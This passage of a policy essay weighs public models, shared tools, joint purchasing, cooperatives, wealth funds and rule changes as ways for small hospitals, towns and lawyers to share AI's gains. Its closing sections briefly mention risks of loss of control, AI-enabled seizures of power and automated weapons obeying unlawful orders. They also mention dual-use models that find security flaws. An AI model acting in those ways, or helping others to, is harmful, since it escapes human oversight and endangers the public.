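| Regional Extension Centers | Advice and practical help | Too few skilled staff | Most practices could not pay for help once the grants ended |
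| Group purchasing of records | Joint negotiation | Weak bargaining power | Large vendors had little reason to take part |
| Rural electric cooperatives | Loans, engineering, standard contracts and local ownership | No company willing to serve farms | Most cooperatives still bought their power |

The license is often the smaller part of an AI tool's cost, so extension centers fit the problem better than subscription subsidies. They would probably need permanent funding, because AI tools need retesting and staff need new training as the models change. Agricultural extension has lasted much longer than the health-record centers did. NCHEMS (2026), a higher education research center, describes it as still deeply integrated into communities across the country's more than 3,000 counties. But its long life does not show how much it has helped those communities.

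### How AI differs from electricity

A kilowatt-hour does the same work on a farm as in a factory, so connecting every farm to the grid closed most of the gap in access. The quality of AI, however, varies between models and between users. Giving every rural hospital a basic model would therefore close the adoption gap but not the capability gap.

An electric milking machine saves a farmer the same labor even if the power company has a better one, but the value of AI in a negotiation depends partly on what the other side has. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the same model got a smaller share against a stronger opponent. A common minimum standard for AI would therefore help mainly with routine work.

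AI also changes faster than earlier technologies did. A power line lasts for decades, so a 25-year loan made sense. An AI model may be out of date within months, and a list of required features, like the one for health records, could be obsolete before the first payments went out. Public money would have a longer-lasting benefit if it paid for secure connections to records, trained staff and tests that an institution can repeat with each new model. Alberta's AI scribe, for example, no longer runs on its first model.

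Basic access to AI can spread much faster than electricity did, because nobody has to build a line to each customer and any clinic with an internet connection can rent a model. But renting leaves the clinic dependent on its supplier, as the cooperatives were on wholesale power. An open-weight model run jointly by a group of hospitals could serve the same purpose as the cooperatives' generators, even if the hospitals seldom used it. The model would have to be good enough, and the group well enough staffed, for a vendor to believe that the hospitals could switch. Some shared projects of this kind are already being tested.

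## Shared models, cooperatives and public services now on trial

Governments, universities and groups of users already share AI among institutions that are too small to build their own. Depending on the project, they share a model, the computers that run it, a finished tool, testing and legal review, purchasing, or ownership of the supplier. Most of these projects make AI cheaper, but fewer supply the staff and testing that small institutions lack. Their evaluations have mostly measured the number of users and hours saved, so they cannot show whether anyone got a better contract or a higher payment.

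### A public model

Apertus is a free language model built by Swiss public institutions. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, lead the project with the national supercomputing center, CSCS. They released version 1.5 in July 2026. CSCS (2026) describes the long-term goal as an open alternative to commercial models. Anyone may download Apertus, and unlike most developers of open-weight models, the team publishes its training data, code and methods.

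The model is well behind the best open-weight ones. The developers' paper, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), compares their largest version, which has 70 billion parameters, with smaller models from Alibaba and Google. The table shows percentage scores when every model answers without working through the problem first.

| Test | Apertus 1.5 | Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B | Google's Gemma 4 31B |
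|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 76.5 | 89.5 | 90.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 32.1 | 61.8 | 72.1 |
| Programming | 70.3 | 96.2 | 92.0 |
| Following instructions | 87.8 | 88.0 | 90.9 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 69.8 | 74.3 | 77.8 |

The science test has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. Apertus follows instructions almost as well as the other two, but it trails them even on questions about Switzerland. Open-weight models lag behind the best commercial models, so Apertus trails those by even more.

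Apertus is also a poor fit for the work that matters most in a dispute. Xu and colleagues say they did not design its training for agents, and the model cannot combine step-by-step reasoning with the use of outside tools. An agent that appeals denied claims would need to do both. On short factual questions, the large version gave a wrong answer about 60% of the time and a correct one 23% of the time. A hospital could reduce such errors by giving the model the relevant contract, but it would still need the model to stick to the text. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested exactly that with a tool that answers residents' questions from city documents. It found Apertus behind commercial models and has not used it for clients, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

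Translation is the main exception. Bilingual reviewers gave the small version of Apertus 77% for translating German into Sursilvan, a variety of the Swiss language Romansh, while two other small open models scored below 4%. Commercial developers have little reason to serve a language with so few speakers, so public money makes an obvious difference here. The canton of Ticino has also decided to use Apertus to translate administrative documents, including personal papers that its migration office handles.

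By September 2026, people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, but its community lead knew of only about 70 outside deployments. Downloading a model is free and often doesn't lead to a deployment. The true number of deployments is probably higher, since nobody has to report one.

A public model could also help institutions that never use it, just as the option of building a generator helped electric cooperatives. This only works if the vendor believes its customers could switch. Apertus partly meets this condition. At least five companies rent out access to it, so a customer can change hosts and keep the same model. A compressed version fits on a single 96-gigabyte graphics card, which a group of hospitals could afford to run. But a hospital that wanted a fallback today would do better with Gemma or Qwen, which are also free to download. A public model is mostly useful as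 insurance in case companies stop releasing good models, and it is more valuable if its quality stays close to theirs.

Keeping Apertus close to the leading models takes a lot of computing power. The project had an allocation of 9 million hours of graphics-processor time for version 1.5 and related work. According to Swissinfo, Apertus already uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources, and people disagree about whether it should. An engineer at Artificialy, a Ticino company that uses the model, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

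### Tools that governments build

A government can avoid the cost of training a model by building a tool on existing ones. In Britain, the government's Incubator for AI built Minute, which transcribes meetings and drafts the notes. In 2025, it offered English councils a free trial. Fifty-two applied, the incubator chose 25, and 22 took part, with more than 400 users. The Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government* puts the running cost at less than £3 per user per month. This covers the technology but not the engineers or the two advisers whom the association assigned to the trial. About half of the running cost is fixed, so with 4,000 users instead of 400 and the same fixed cost, the cost per user would have fallen to about £1.65.

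Councils rated their willingness to recommend the tool at 8.5 out of 10, and some users reported that it halved the time they spent on notes. The UK government announced that early research showed a saving of 60 minutes of paperwork for every hour-long meeting. None of these results came with a comparison group, and the last comes from the government, which built the tool.

The trial shows more about the work a free tool still leaves to each council. Every council had to do its own checks on data protection, security and equality before staff could start. Only 14% finished within two weeks, and 41% took more than a month. The councils asked similar questions in different ways, and many began by drafting documents that another council had already written. Wokingham, which had tried the tool early, shared its assessments as templates. In all, 81% of councils said the group's support had helped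 them complete the checks.

Almost two-thirds of councils also called staff skills at least a moderate barrier, and one reported that some employees did not know what a browser was. Among the three councils that dropped out, the most common reason was a lack of staff time to set up and test the tool. All 25 councils had volunteered, so a typical small council would probably have more difficulty.

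When the trial ended, the incubator published Minute's code so that councils could run it themselves. Of the 22 councils, five preferred to do so in some form, nine wanted central government to run the tool, two wanted another council to run it, and six were unsure. None chose a commercial host. One council said it lacked the skills to install open-source software. Alberta's free scribe has also had difficulty finding users.

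The trial also gives some evidence on whether a shared tool can fit many different users. Councils first asked for templates tailored to their own meetings, which would have been hard to maintain at scale. The incubator instead built templates for common situations, and councils adapted them. For example, they used the planning template for other long meetings. General templates work for notes because an employee can easily correct the notes. A tool that checks a hospital's payments against its contracts would need a closer fit, because contracts differ between hospitals.

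The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government is building a successor for housing officers, whose needs differ less between councils. MHCLG Digital's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026) sets a target of about 1,000 users in at least 12 councils by the end of the financial year, and the ministry may open the tool to all English councils from spring 2027. Before the trial starts, the ministry will record how long officers spend on case notes and the size of their backlogs. It will also test accuracy and bias continuously for everyone, so no council has to do that alone.

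Shared testing can be cheap. The same ministry paid a planning service in the Cambridge area £45,000 to try out its AI planning tool with five other authorities, according to MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026). That is £9,000 per authority. The five differ in size, location and software, so the trial should reveal problems that depend on local conditions.

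### State assistants that stop at the state

New Jersey built a chat assistant for its employees. It costs about $1 per user per month, according to Route Fifty's *How New Jersey’s AI assistant saves the state time and money* (2025). The state pays OpenAI and Anthropic to use their models and hosts everything on its own cloud accounts. It can therefore offer current commercial models and change suppliers without retraining staff on new software.

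The New Jersey Innovation Authority reports that more than 20,000 people had sent the assistant 1.3 million prompts by June 2026. That is about 65 prompts per person in total, and such light use probably helps keep the cost at $1. About 20% of state employees have logged in at least once.

The low price also depends on a team that no small town could hire. In Eckholm's *An interview with Dave Cole*, the state's chief innovation officer says the authority has about 80 full-time staff, and advises other states to begin by building a team. Besides a chatbot, the team has built a tool for a state agency that had taken up to three weeks to review documents from small businesses. The tool checks each document on upload, so applicants can correct mistakes at once.

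New Jersey's towns get little of this directly. Cole says the authority's mandate and funding are mainly for state programs, although it works with towns on shared matters such as building permits. A bill listed in BillTrack50's *NJ A2616* (2026) would spend $1.5 million on a state AI program and on courses run with county governments, but it was still in committee when last listed. The assistant's code is public, but a town can use it only if it has someone to install it.

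California makes a similar distinction between state departments and local governments. Its assistant, Poppy, gives employees a choice of several companies' models, and more than 2,700 people in over 70 departments used it during a free trial. The state made it available to all state departments in July 2026, according to the California Department of Technology's *Poppy* (2026). That month, cities and counties were offered a 50% discount that the state had negotiated on Anthropic's Claude, with free training and technical help, according to the department's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026). State employees can therefore switch between suppliers within one tool, while the discount for local governments applies to only one supplier.

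### Shared contracts and joint purchasing

AI vendors were reluctant to answer when the city of San José asked how their products used data. Other governments had the same trouble, so about 50 agencies met in November 2023 and formed what became the GovAI Coalition, according to City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. By 2026, it had more than 3,000 members from 900 agencies and was becoming an independent nonprofit. Its members write documents that any government can copy, including an AI policy, a contract for vendors to sign, and a fact sheet where vendors disclose how they trained and tested a product. Vendors may not sit on the coalition's purchasing committee.

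These documents save a town attorney days of work. Their effect on bargaining power depends on how many agencies insist on them. A vendor can easily refuse a fact sheet to one town of 2,000 people, but not to 900 agencies that will buy from somebody else. But members are not committed to rejecting a vendor that refuses, and the coalition publishes counts of its members and documents, not of vendor concessions.

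By August 2025, the GovAI Coalition had also collected more than 100 contracts that other agencies could join. Pavilion, a procurement company, hosts a free collection of them. A town can use such a contract without running its own competition. It can also see what another government agreed to pay, information that vendors have but town clerks usually lack.

Larger purchasing groups already offer AI in this way or plan to. Sourcewell, a public cooperative in Minnesota, asked AI suppliers for bids in 2026 on behalf of thousands of public bodies in the United States and Canada, according to a notice reposted by Govly. TXShare, a Texas group, lets any American local government join for free, typically within one business day, according to NCTCOG's *New Agreement Gives Local Governments Access to 500+ Cooperative Purchasing Contracts*.

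Shared purchasing can spread a bad contract as easily as a good one. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) reports that states negotiated more than four-fifths of the AI contracts in one national dataset through a single purchasing program, in which one state agrees the terms and others adopt them. Of the 3,771 clauses that Kim and Kesari classified in 215 AI contracts from Utah, California and Florida, about 5% dealt with transparency, such as a right to audit the system, and 2.4% dealt with fairness and accountability. A count of clauses is a rough measure, since one strong audit clause can be enough. But the national contracts lasted seven years on average, so a town that joins one with a missing clause may go without that protection through several generations of AI.

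Joint purchasing of health record systems largely failed because big vendors had little reason to take part. AI vendors seem more willing, probably because they are still competing for public customers. This competition gives buyers bargaining power that they may lose once most towns have settled on a supplier.

### What happens when a discount ends

Vendors' discounts address the main objection to public models by giving small institutions the same model that large ones use. In September 2026, OpenAI extended a federal deal to every state, local and tribal government in the United States, on terms set out in its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). Governments pay half the usual price for what they use, with no minimum purchase and no license fee, which is normally $15 per user per month. The offer includes the GPT-6 Astra model, training, and tools for controlling spending.

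OpenAI's offer ends on December 31, 2028. Suppose a town with 20 employees spends $3,000 a year at the discounted rate. At today's full prices, the same use would cost $6,000, plus $3,600 in license fees, so the bill would more than triple to $9,600. The town can plan for this because the date is public. Competition may also have lowered prices by then, or OpenAI may renew the offer.

Introductory deals let federal agencies try AI before committing to a long purchase. As those deals expire, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the federal government, is renewing some of them. The new OpenAI deal charges by use, which a GSA official called the logical next step now that agencies rely on AI in their regular work. The government kept a 50% discount, but it is a very large customer, and a town negotiating its own renewal would have less bargaining power.

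The end of California's free Poppy trial shows that a public tool can also leave its users with extra work. When the trial closed in June 2026, users had a month of normal access to start exporting their data before the state froze the system, according to the California Department of Technology's *Poppy Pilot*. They could then move to the permanent version, but each department needed someone to manage the change.

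The power a vendor gains by offering a discount depends on what the customer builds while it lasts. An employee who uses a chatbot to summarize documents can switch to another chatbot in an afternoon, but an agent that files permits through a connection to the town's records is much harder to replace. A town can protect itself by keeping its data and instructions in a form that other products can read, and by testing a second model before the discount ends. Both take staff time, which the discount does not cover.

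Hospitals have had similar offers. In 2024, Microsoft began offering small independent rural hospitals up to 75% off some security products, and it gave some larger rural hospitals a free year of its most advanced security software. When the free year ends, a hospital has to pay for the software, replace it or lose the protection, and switching security software carries its own risks.

### Public money for rural health

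The Rural Health Transformation Program is much larger than any vendor's discount. Congress created it in 2025 to give states $50 billion over five years, and the law lists AI among the technologies that states may help rural hospitals adopt. The federal government divides half of the money equally among states with approved plans, and the rest according to factors such as rural population and state policy. All 50 states are taking part, so each state's share of the equal half is $100 million per year.

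The program is better suited to building something rural hospitals can share than to covering their losses. Its $10 billion a year exceeds the $6 billion in higher payments that the Center for Healthcare Quality and Payment Reform says rural hospitals at risk of closing need, but its rules limit how much states can spend on patient care. The same law also reduces Medicaid spending, on which many of these hospitals depend.

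A state could use the money to create a team that tests AI tools, reviews contracts and helps with installation. A team that cost $1 million a year, or 1% of the state's equal share, and served 50 rural hospitals would provide each with $20,000 worth of help. Independent hospitals in several states have formed networks in which each hospital keeps its own board, and they could also set up such a team through these networks. At present, small hospitals such as Grande Ronde often get this help from a larger institution that also decides which tools they can use.

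A state could just as easily spend the money on subscriptions. That would be faster and would let the state report a large number of hospitals with AI, but it would risk the same dependence on vendors that followed the health-record subsidies. Either way, the funding is due to end after five years. Most of the advice centers for electronic records closed when their grants ran out, so a testing team would need members willing to pay for it by the time the five years are up.

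### Cooperatives

Like the farmers' electric cooperatives, an AI cooperative belongs to its users, who usually have one vote each however much they buy. For example, READ-COOP, based in Innsbruck, Austria, has since 2019 run Transkribus, a service that uses AI to turn scans of handwritten historical documents into text. Archives, libraries, universities and individual researchers buy shares and vote on how the cooperative is run. Members and non-members both pay for the pages they process, and the cooperative puts any profit back into the service.

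Transkribus also shows what small institutions can gain by pooling data. An archive can transcribe some pages by hand, train a recognition model on them and let others use it. Hundreds of archives together have examples of far more kinds of handwriting than any one of them has. Independent hospitals could pool their denied claims and appeals in the same way to learn which arguments work with which insurer. That would reduce one of the insurer's biggest advantages, which a better model alone cannot do. The hospitals would have to protect patients' privacy, and antitrust law would restrict what they could share about prices.

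Cooperatives have trouble raising money because outside investors want control or a share of the profits. Most of Transkribus's early development took place in research projects funded by the European Union, so READ-COOP did not have to pay for it. A group of small hospitals could not pay to train a frontier model, but it could adapt an open-weight model or rent a commercial one. Alberta built its scribe with a grant of about US$730,000. If 50 hospitals had split that sum, each would have paid about $14,600.

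Slow decisions are a more serious problem. Fifty hospitals may need months to agree on a product, and by then a different model may be the best. A cooperative can limit the delay by letting members vote on the budget and the managers while its staff choose the models. Credit unions, themselves cooperatives, have long worked this way through jointly owned companies that process their payments and data. General-purpose AI also threatens cooperatives with a specialized product. Commercial models have become much better at reading old handwriting, so READ-COOP has to offer archives something more, such as control over their documents and a tool that suits their work.

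### Which costs each option reduces

In the break-even formula for AI scribes, sharing the fixed cost can help small practices more than a discount on licenses. With a license at $1,200 per clinician and a fixed cost of $50,000 a year, a practice needs 28 clinicians to break even. A 50% discount on the license lowers that to 21, while halving the fixed cost instead lowers it to 14.

| Option | Price | Staff | Testing and legal review |
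|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | Free to download, but not to run | Little help | General tests only |
| Government-built tool | Free or cheap while funding lasts | Hosting and some training | Shared in part, with local approval |
| Shared templates | Little effect | Saves drafting time | Strong help |
| Joint purchasing | Often lower | Saves running a competition | Only as good as the first contract |
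| Vendor discount | Much lower until it ends | Training | Little help |
| Cooperative | Depends on its size | Members can share specialists | Members can share tests |

Vendor discounts and public models mostly reduce the price, which is the smaller part of the cost for many institutions. Templates and shared testing reduce the fixed cost and need the least money, but they attract less attention because they don't give anyone a new tool. The options also work better together. A town that buys Claude or ChatGPT at half price gets more from it if another town has already tested it on zoning documents and published its contract.

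Small law firms fall outside most of these arrangements. A solo lawyer cannot use a state's assistant, join the GovAI Coalition or claim a government discount, and neither can most legal aid offices, because they are private nonprofits. Bar associations and legal aid funders could test tools and negotiate prices for them, much as San José did for cities. Lawyers might find it easier to share tools than hospitals do, because lawyers work from the same public court decisions and their tools need fewer connections to local records.

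## What this implies for sharing the gains of advanced AI

*Democratising AI* (2023) treats profit sharing as one of several things people mean by making AI democratic. Shared tools are another way to spread the gains of AI. Governments could also give people money, help small parties bargain together, or change the rules for dealing with larger ones. Each approach assumes that small institutions lack something different. The evidence so far favors changing the rules, because payment rates and deadlines affect small institutions whether or not they have good AI.

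### Sharing money

Proposals to share money assume that advanced AI will make its owners very rich while reducing the value of other people's work. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* says wealth would mostly go to those who "own the robots."

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. The amount would depend on a company's profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

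| Part of the company's yearly profit | Share it donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of GWP | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% of GWP | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% of GWP | 20% |
| Above 10% of GWP | 50% |

These rates work like income tax brackets. In one example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when GWP is $268 trillion. It donates nothing from the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.41 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. The donation totals $488 billion, just under 10% of its profit.

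Companies might agree because the promise costs little while such profits are unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost at about $650 million in present terms for a company with a 1% chance of earning them. But the clause would pay out very little until AI had transformed the economy. If gross world product were $120 trillion, a company with a profit of $200 billion would owe $800 million. The center that campaigns for rural hospitals at risk of closing estimates that they need about $6 billion a year.

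O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes might be better overall. But the clause needs the consent of companies rather than political majorities, and it can send money abroad. A company might still evade it through accounting.

In 2026, politicians and AI companies turned to public ownership. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders for a one-time tax, paid in stock. The tax would give a federal fund half of each AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales. The fund could pay out 5% of the stock's average value each year. Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion, Tom's Hardware reports, so the payout would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 per American. But the fund could not sell its stock, so the money would have to come from dividends, and many AI companies make no profit.

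OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sanders that the public should own part of AI companies, but not 50%, according to *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026). Altman later suggested 5%, which would pay about $100 per person on the same assumptions. In July, *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (Axios, 2026) described OpenAI's talks with the government as very preliminary. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026), by a British member of parliament, calls for a National AI Dividend Fund.

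Anthropic (2026) proposes investment accounts for all working-age Americans, starting with children, young adults and the workers most exposed to AI. The accounts could hold shares in AI companies. It also lists possible responses to unemployment above historical peaks, such as a basic income and a levy on tokens or computing power, but doesn't yet endorse any of them.

These plans pay people rather than institutions. An annual dividend of $1,000 per person would bring the 660 residents of Panton, Vermont, a total of $660,000. But the town office would have the same few employees to answer vendors' records requests, unless residents agreed to pay more tax.

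A public fund could also concentrate power. Sanders wants the public to be able to stop harmful AI projects, so the fund would hold voting shares. A seven-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee the fund. Whoever controlled that board would have influence over every large American AI company.

### Sharing access

Guaranteed access makes sense if price or availability is what keeps people from using AI. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* includes a "Right to AI," under which governments would treat AI as essential infrastructure, make it affordable and provide training. The right would cover schools, workers, small businesses and underserved communities, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper*. OpenAI had already argued in Semafor's *To get AI right, it should be a right*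 that other rights will follow from access to AI.

OpenAI describes the proposals in its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) as "early and exploratory". The company profits when more people use AI. Tech Policy Press points out that it lobbied against a California bill that would have created a public computing cluster for start-ups, researchers and community groups, though OpenAI may have objected mainly to other parts of the bill, or to a state regulating AI at all.

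A public cluster helps organizations that have engineers. Most small institutions would get more from guaranteed use of a finished model, but even that may be worth little. If a model drafts an appeal for 30 cents, as in the earlier estimate, free use for 1,000 appeals would save a hospital $300, but its staff would still need more than 330 hours to review them at 20 minutes each.

Sharp and colleagues distinguish access to a model from access to a working agent, which also needs supporting software and expertise. A right to AI that included paid reviewers and connections to records would be much more useful to small institutions than a free subscription, but also much more expensive.

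### Bargaining together over information

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that the people who produce the information AI companies need are in a weak bargaining position because anyone can copy it for almost nothing. Competition therefore pushes its price toward zero, however much it cost to produce. Organizations with enough capital to collect and process information from many people keep most of the value. AI makes this worse by making information easier to find and use.

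Vincent and colleagues want journalists, researchers and others to form coalitions. Trusted organizations would negotiate with AI companies on their behalf over payment, reporting and permitted uses.

Small hospitals might also negotiate together over their billing records, if they protected patients' privacy. Suppose 100 hospitals have equally useful records, and a vendor would gain $10 million from training a model on the records of any 60. A hospital that negotiates alone gets almost nothing, because the vendor can replace it. If all 100 negotiate together and get half the gain, each hospital receives $50,000. The coalition needs at least 41 members, because otherwise the vendor can find 60 hospitals outside it.

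Antitrust law may forbid some of these coalitions. Vincent and colleagues ask regulators for safe harbors, rules that spell out which kinds of joint negotiation are legal, and note that US states may be able to permit more. Members must also be able to withhold their information. A town cannot use its software contracts as leverage, because public records laws require it to give them to anyone who asks.

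Vincent and colleagues think regulation and open models would not be enough by themselves. AI companies have political influence, and countries struggle to coordinate their rules. Open models spread power only if they keep nearly matching the best closed ones and if people can profit from them without much capital. But the proposal for coalitions is untested. Group purchasing of health records failed because large vendors could ignore the buyers. A coalition with records that a vendor could not get elsewhere would be harder to ignore.

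### Changing the rules of the contest

Some rules determine who gets what regardless of how good each side's AI is. In the hospital contract that illustrated Nash's model, the hospital got $4 million when the two sides were equally good negotiators and $3.5 million when the insurer was better. If the law guaranteed the hospital $4 million, the insurer could not use its advantage to push the price lower. But the contract is worth $10 million in total and the insurer gets $5 million without it, so if the guarantee were above $5 million, the insurer would do better to leave.

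Default rules determine what happens when one side does nothing. Spanish Peaks loses any appeal that misses its deadline, and people who don't answer a debt collector's lawsuit usually lose too. A legislature could shift some of that burden, for example by canceling a denial if the insurer gave no specific reason within a set time, or by paying courts to check a collector's documents properly.

If 4% of default judgments were wrongful, as in the Los Angeles audit, thorough checks in a court with 9,400 defaults would stop 376 wrongful judgments, even if no defendant used AI.

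Disclosure rules could help regulators more than they help small institutions. If insurers had to report which denials involved AI, a regulator could test whether insurers target providers that seldom appeal. A notice on each denial letter would help less, because a hospital too busy to appeal wouldn't have time to study the notices either.

Pattison and colleagues propose that anyone entitled to use an online service should normally be able to have an AI agent use it for them. The agent would disclose whom it represents, and the platform would disclose how it treats agents. A platform could restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm, and only as much as necessary. For example, an insurer could limit how many appeals an agent filed per minute if its website were overloaded, but it could not ban agents just to reduce appeals.

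American courts have sometimes used a similar test of harm. In 2000, a court stopped an auction-comparison company from using software that generated about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. In 2003, the California Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim against a man who sent mass emails to its employees, because the emails had not damaged its servers. But platforms can ban automated access in their terms of service, so agents would still need new rules.

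To change the rules, small institutions must persuade a legislature to grant protections they cannot negotiate for themselves. Insurers and AI companies are experienced at lobbying as well as negotiating, and can work for years to weaken a rule after it passes. But a good rule protects every hospital in the state, including those too busy to campaign for it.

### Why money and access do not replace each other

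Money can improve an institution's bargaining position as well as its budget. In Rubinstein's model, the side that is hurt less by delay gets more. Even with a better AI agent, a hospital needs money to pay its staff while it waits, so a cash reserve would increase its share of a deal.

The hospital keeps that advantage only as long as it has the money. Federal funding for rural health is due to end after five years, and Congress could change the payments from a wealth fund at any time. A hospital that depends on a yearly grant may also hesitate to oppose whoever awards it.

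Access to AI lets an institution do more for itself. But the institution also needs staff to use the AI, and it needs standing, meaning a right to be heard by someone who can change the decision. A well-drafted appeal is of little use if the insurer has the final word. Saline Township's vote did not stop its data center, and better AI would not have given the township a stronger veto.

A state that wants its rural hospitals to recover more denied claims might therefore need to pay for staff, supply a good model and guarantee an outside review, because any one of these could fail without the others.

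### Small institutions as separate centers of decision

Losing small institutions may matter for more than money, because they can make their own decisions. A hospital can refuse an insurer's contract, a solo lawyer can challenge a government order, and a town council can vote against a data center. If small institutions close or come to depend on larger organizations, fewer people can refuse.

Suppose ten independent hospitals face the same harmful demand, and each has a 20% chance of refusing it. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If two large systems own all ten, and each system has a 20% chance of refusing, the chance of at least one refusal falls to 36%. One refusal can be enough to start a lawsuit or attract a reporter.

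That calculation assumes the hospitals decide independently. If they all take advice from the same AI model, they may all make the same mistake, even though each has its own board. A shared tool could keep small institutions open while making their decisions more alike.

AI could also replace people who might refuse improper orders. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, warns that automated weapons might obey unlawful orders that trained people would be more likely to object to. In less dramatic cases, a clerk in a local office or a hospital administrator can also question an improper instruction.

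Letting institutions decide separately also has drawbacks, since a town that can refuse a data center can also refuse housing that the region badly needs. The argument therefore supports keeping enough independent institutions for refusal to remain possible, but it does not require saving every one.

### Objections

The gap between small institutions and insurers may be trivial compared with the gap between AI developers or governments and everyone else. Amodei thinks powerful AI could allow a surprise seizure of power, and giving every rural hospital a better appeals agent would not prevent that. But people who seize power usually need cooperation from many others, including courts, utilities and local officials, and independent institutions make it harder to get. This protection weakens as AI takes over the work, because those in power then need fewer people. Controls on developers and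 governments are therefore more important than helping hospitals review contracts, but a state can support both.

Today's gaps might also disappear as AI learns to install, test and supervise itself. Sharp and colleagues expect technical skill to matter less as people become able to give agents complex tasks in ordinary language. A clinic might then no longer need an engineer. But the best agents would probably still cost more, and differences in data, cash and legal rights would remain.

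A temporary gap in AI access can also do lasting damage, as the late arrival of electricity did in rural America. If the gap is likely to close soon, there is a stronger case for short-term help that keeps good institutions open than for permanent subsidies for AI tools.

Larger organizations may also serve people better. A big hospital system can offer more specialists and safer software, so patients might gain when it takes over a small hospital. Anthropic raises a similar concern that tax credits for companies that keep their workers can prop up unproductive firms.

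The objection is right that small institutions have no claim to survive just because they are small. But a closure caused by poor terms does not show that the hospital served its patients poorly. Whatever the quality of their care, hospitals can fail because they have too few clerks to file appeals, or prosper because insurers cannot do without them. Patients' health, prices and travel times are better grounds for deciding which hospitals deserve support.

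### Wide access and dangerous abilities

Wide access to the strongest models spreads power, but it may also spread the ability to do serious harm. Amodei proposes that outside experts test models above a certain level of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. OpenAI likewise combines its right to AI with audits, before and after release, for a small number of highly capable models. With such checks in place, a right to AI could not include immediate access to every new model.

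A general release gives small institutions the same model as their counterparties from the first day, but criminals get it too, and if the developer publishes the parameters, nobody can take them back. A model on the developer's servers can have safeguards that block dangerous requests. Small institutions should lose little from these safeguards, because drafting an appeal or checking a contract doesn't require help with weapons or hacking. A clinic could lose more if the safeguards also blocked ordinary questions about infectious diseases.

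With staged access, as in Project Glasswing, defenders get a model before everyone else, and most of them are large organizations. If those organizations also used the model in negotiations, the delay could increase their bargaining advantage over smaller institutions. A large company might schedule a contract renewal for the months when its counterparty had only the older model. A developer could prevent this by limiting early users to the protective work that justified their access.

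Whoever decides when to widen access should preferably not profit from the decision. Axios notes that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a vested interest when it considered limiting a release. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's 5% proposal became public days after Washington delayed the company's GPT-5.6 model. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may be seeking insurance against regulation. Even a public fund with non-voting shares would gain from an early release, so a separate agency should make the safety decision.

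Another option is a trusted intermediary, such as a state office, hospital network or bar association, that holds the access and runs the model for its members. It could check who was asking, keep records and refuse dangerous requests. The developer would have to vet one organization instead of fifty hospitals, and the hospitals could share specialists. But the intermediary would gain power over its members. For example, a large hospital system that ran the service might learn which of its small competitors were in financial trouble. Members would be safer if they elected the managers and could move to another intermediary.

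A general release with safeguards seems better than access through intermediaries for most of what small institutions do, because it is simpler and creates no new gatekeeper. Intermediaries are more useful when an institution needs the same ability that makes a model dangerous. For example, a small town might need a model that can find security flaws in the software that runs its water system, but the same model could help someone attack that system.
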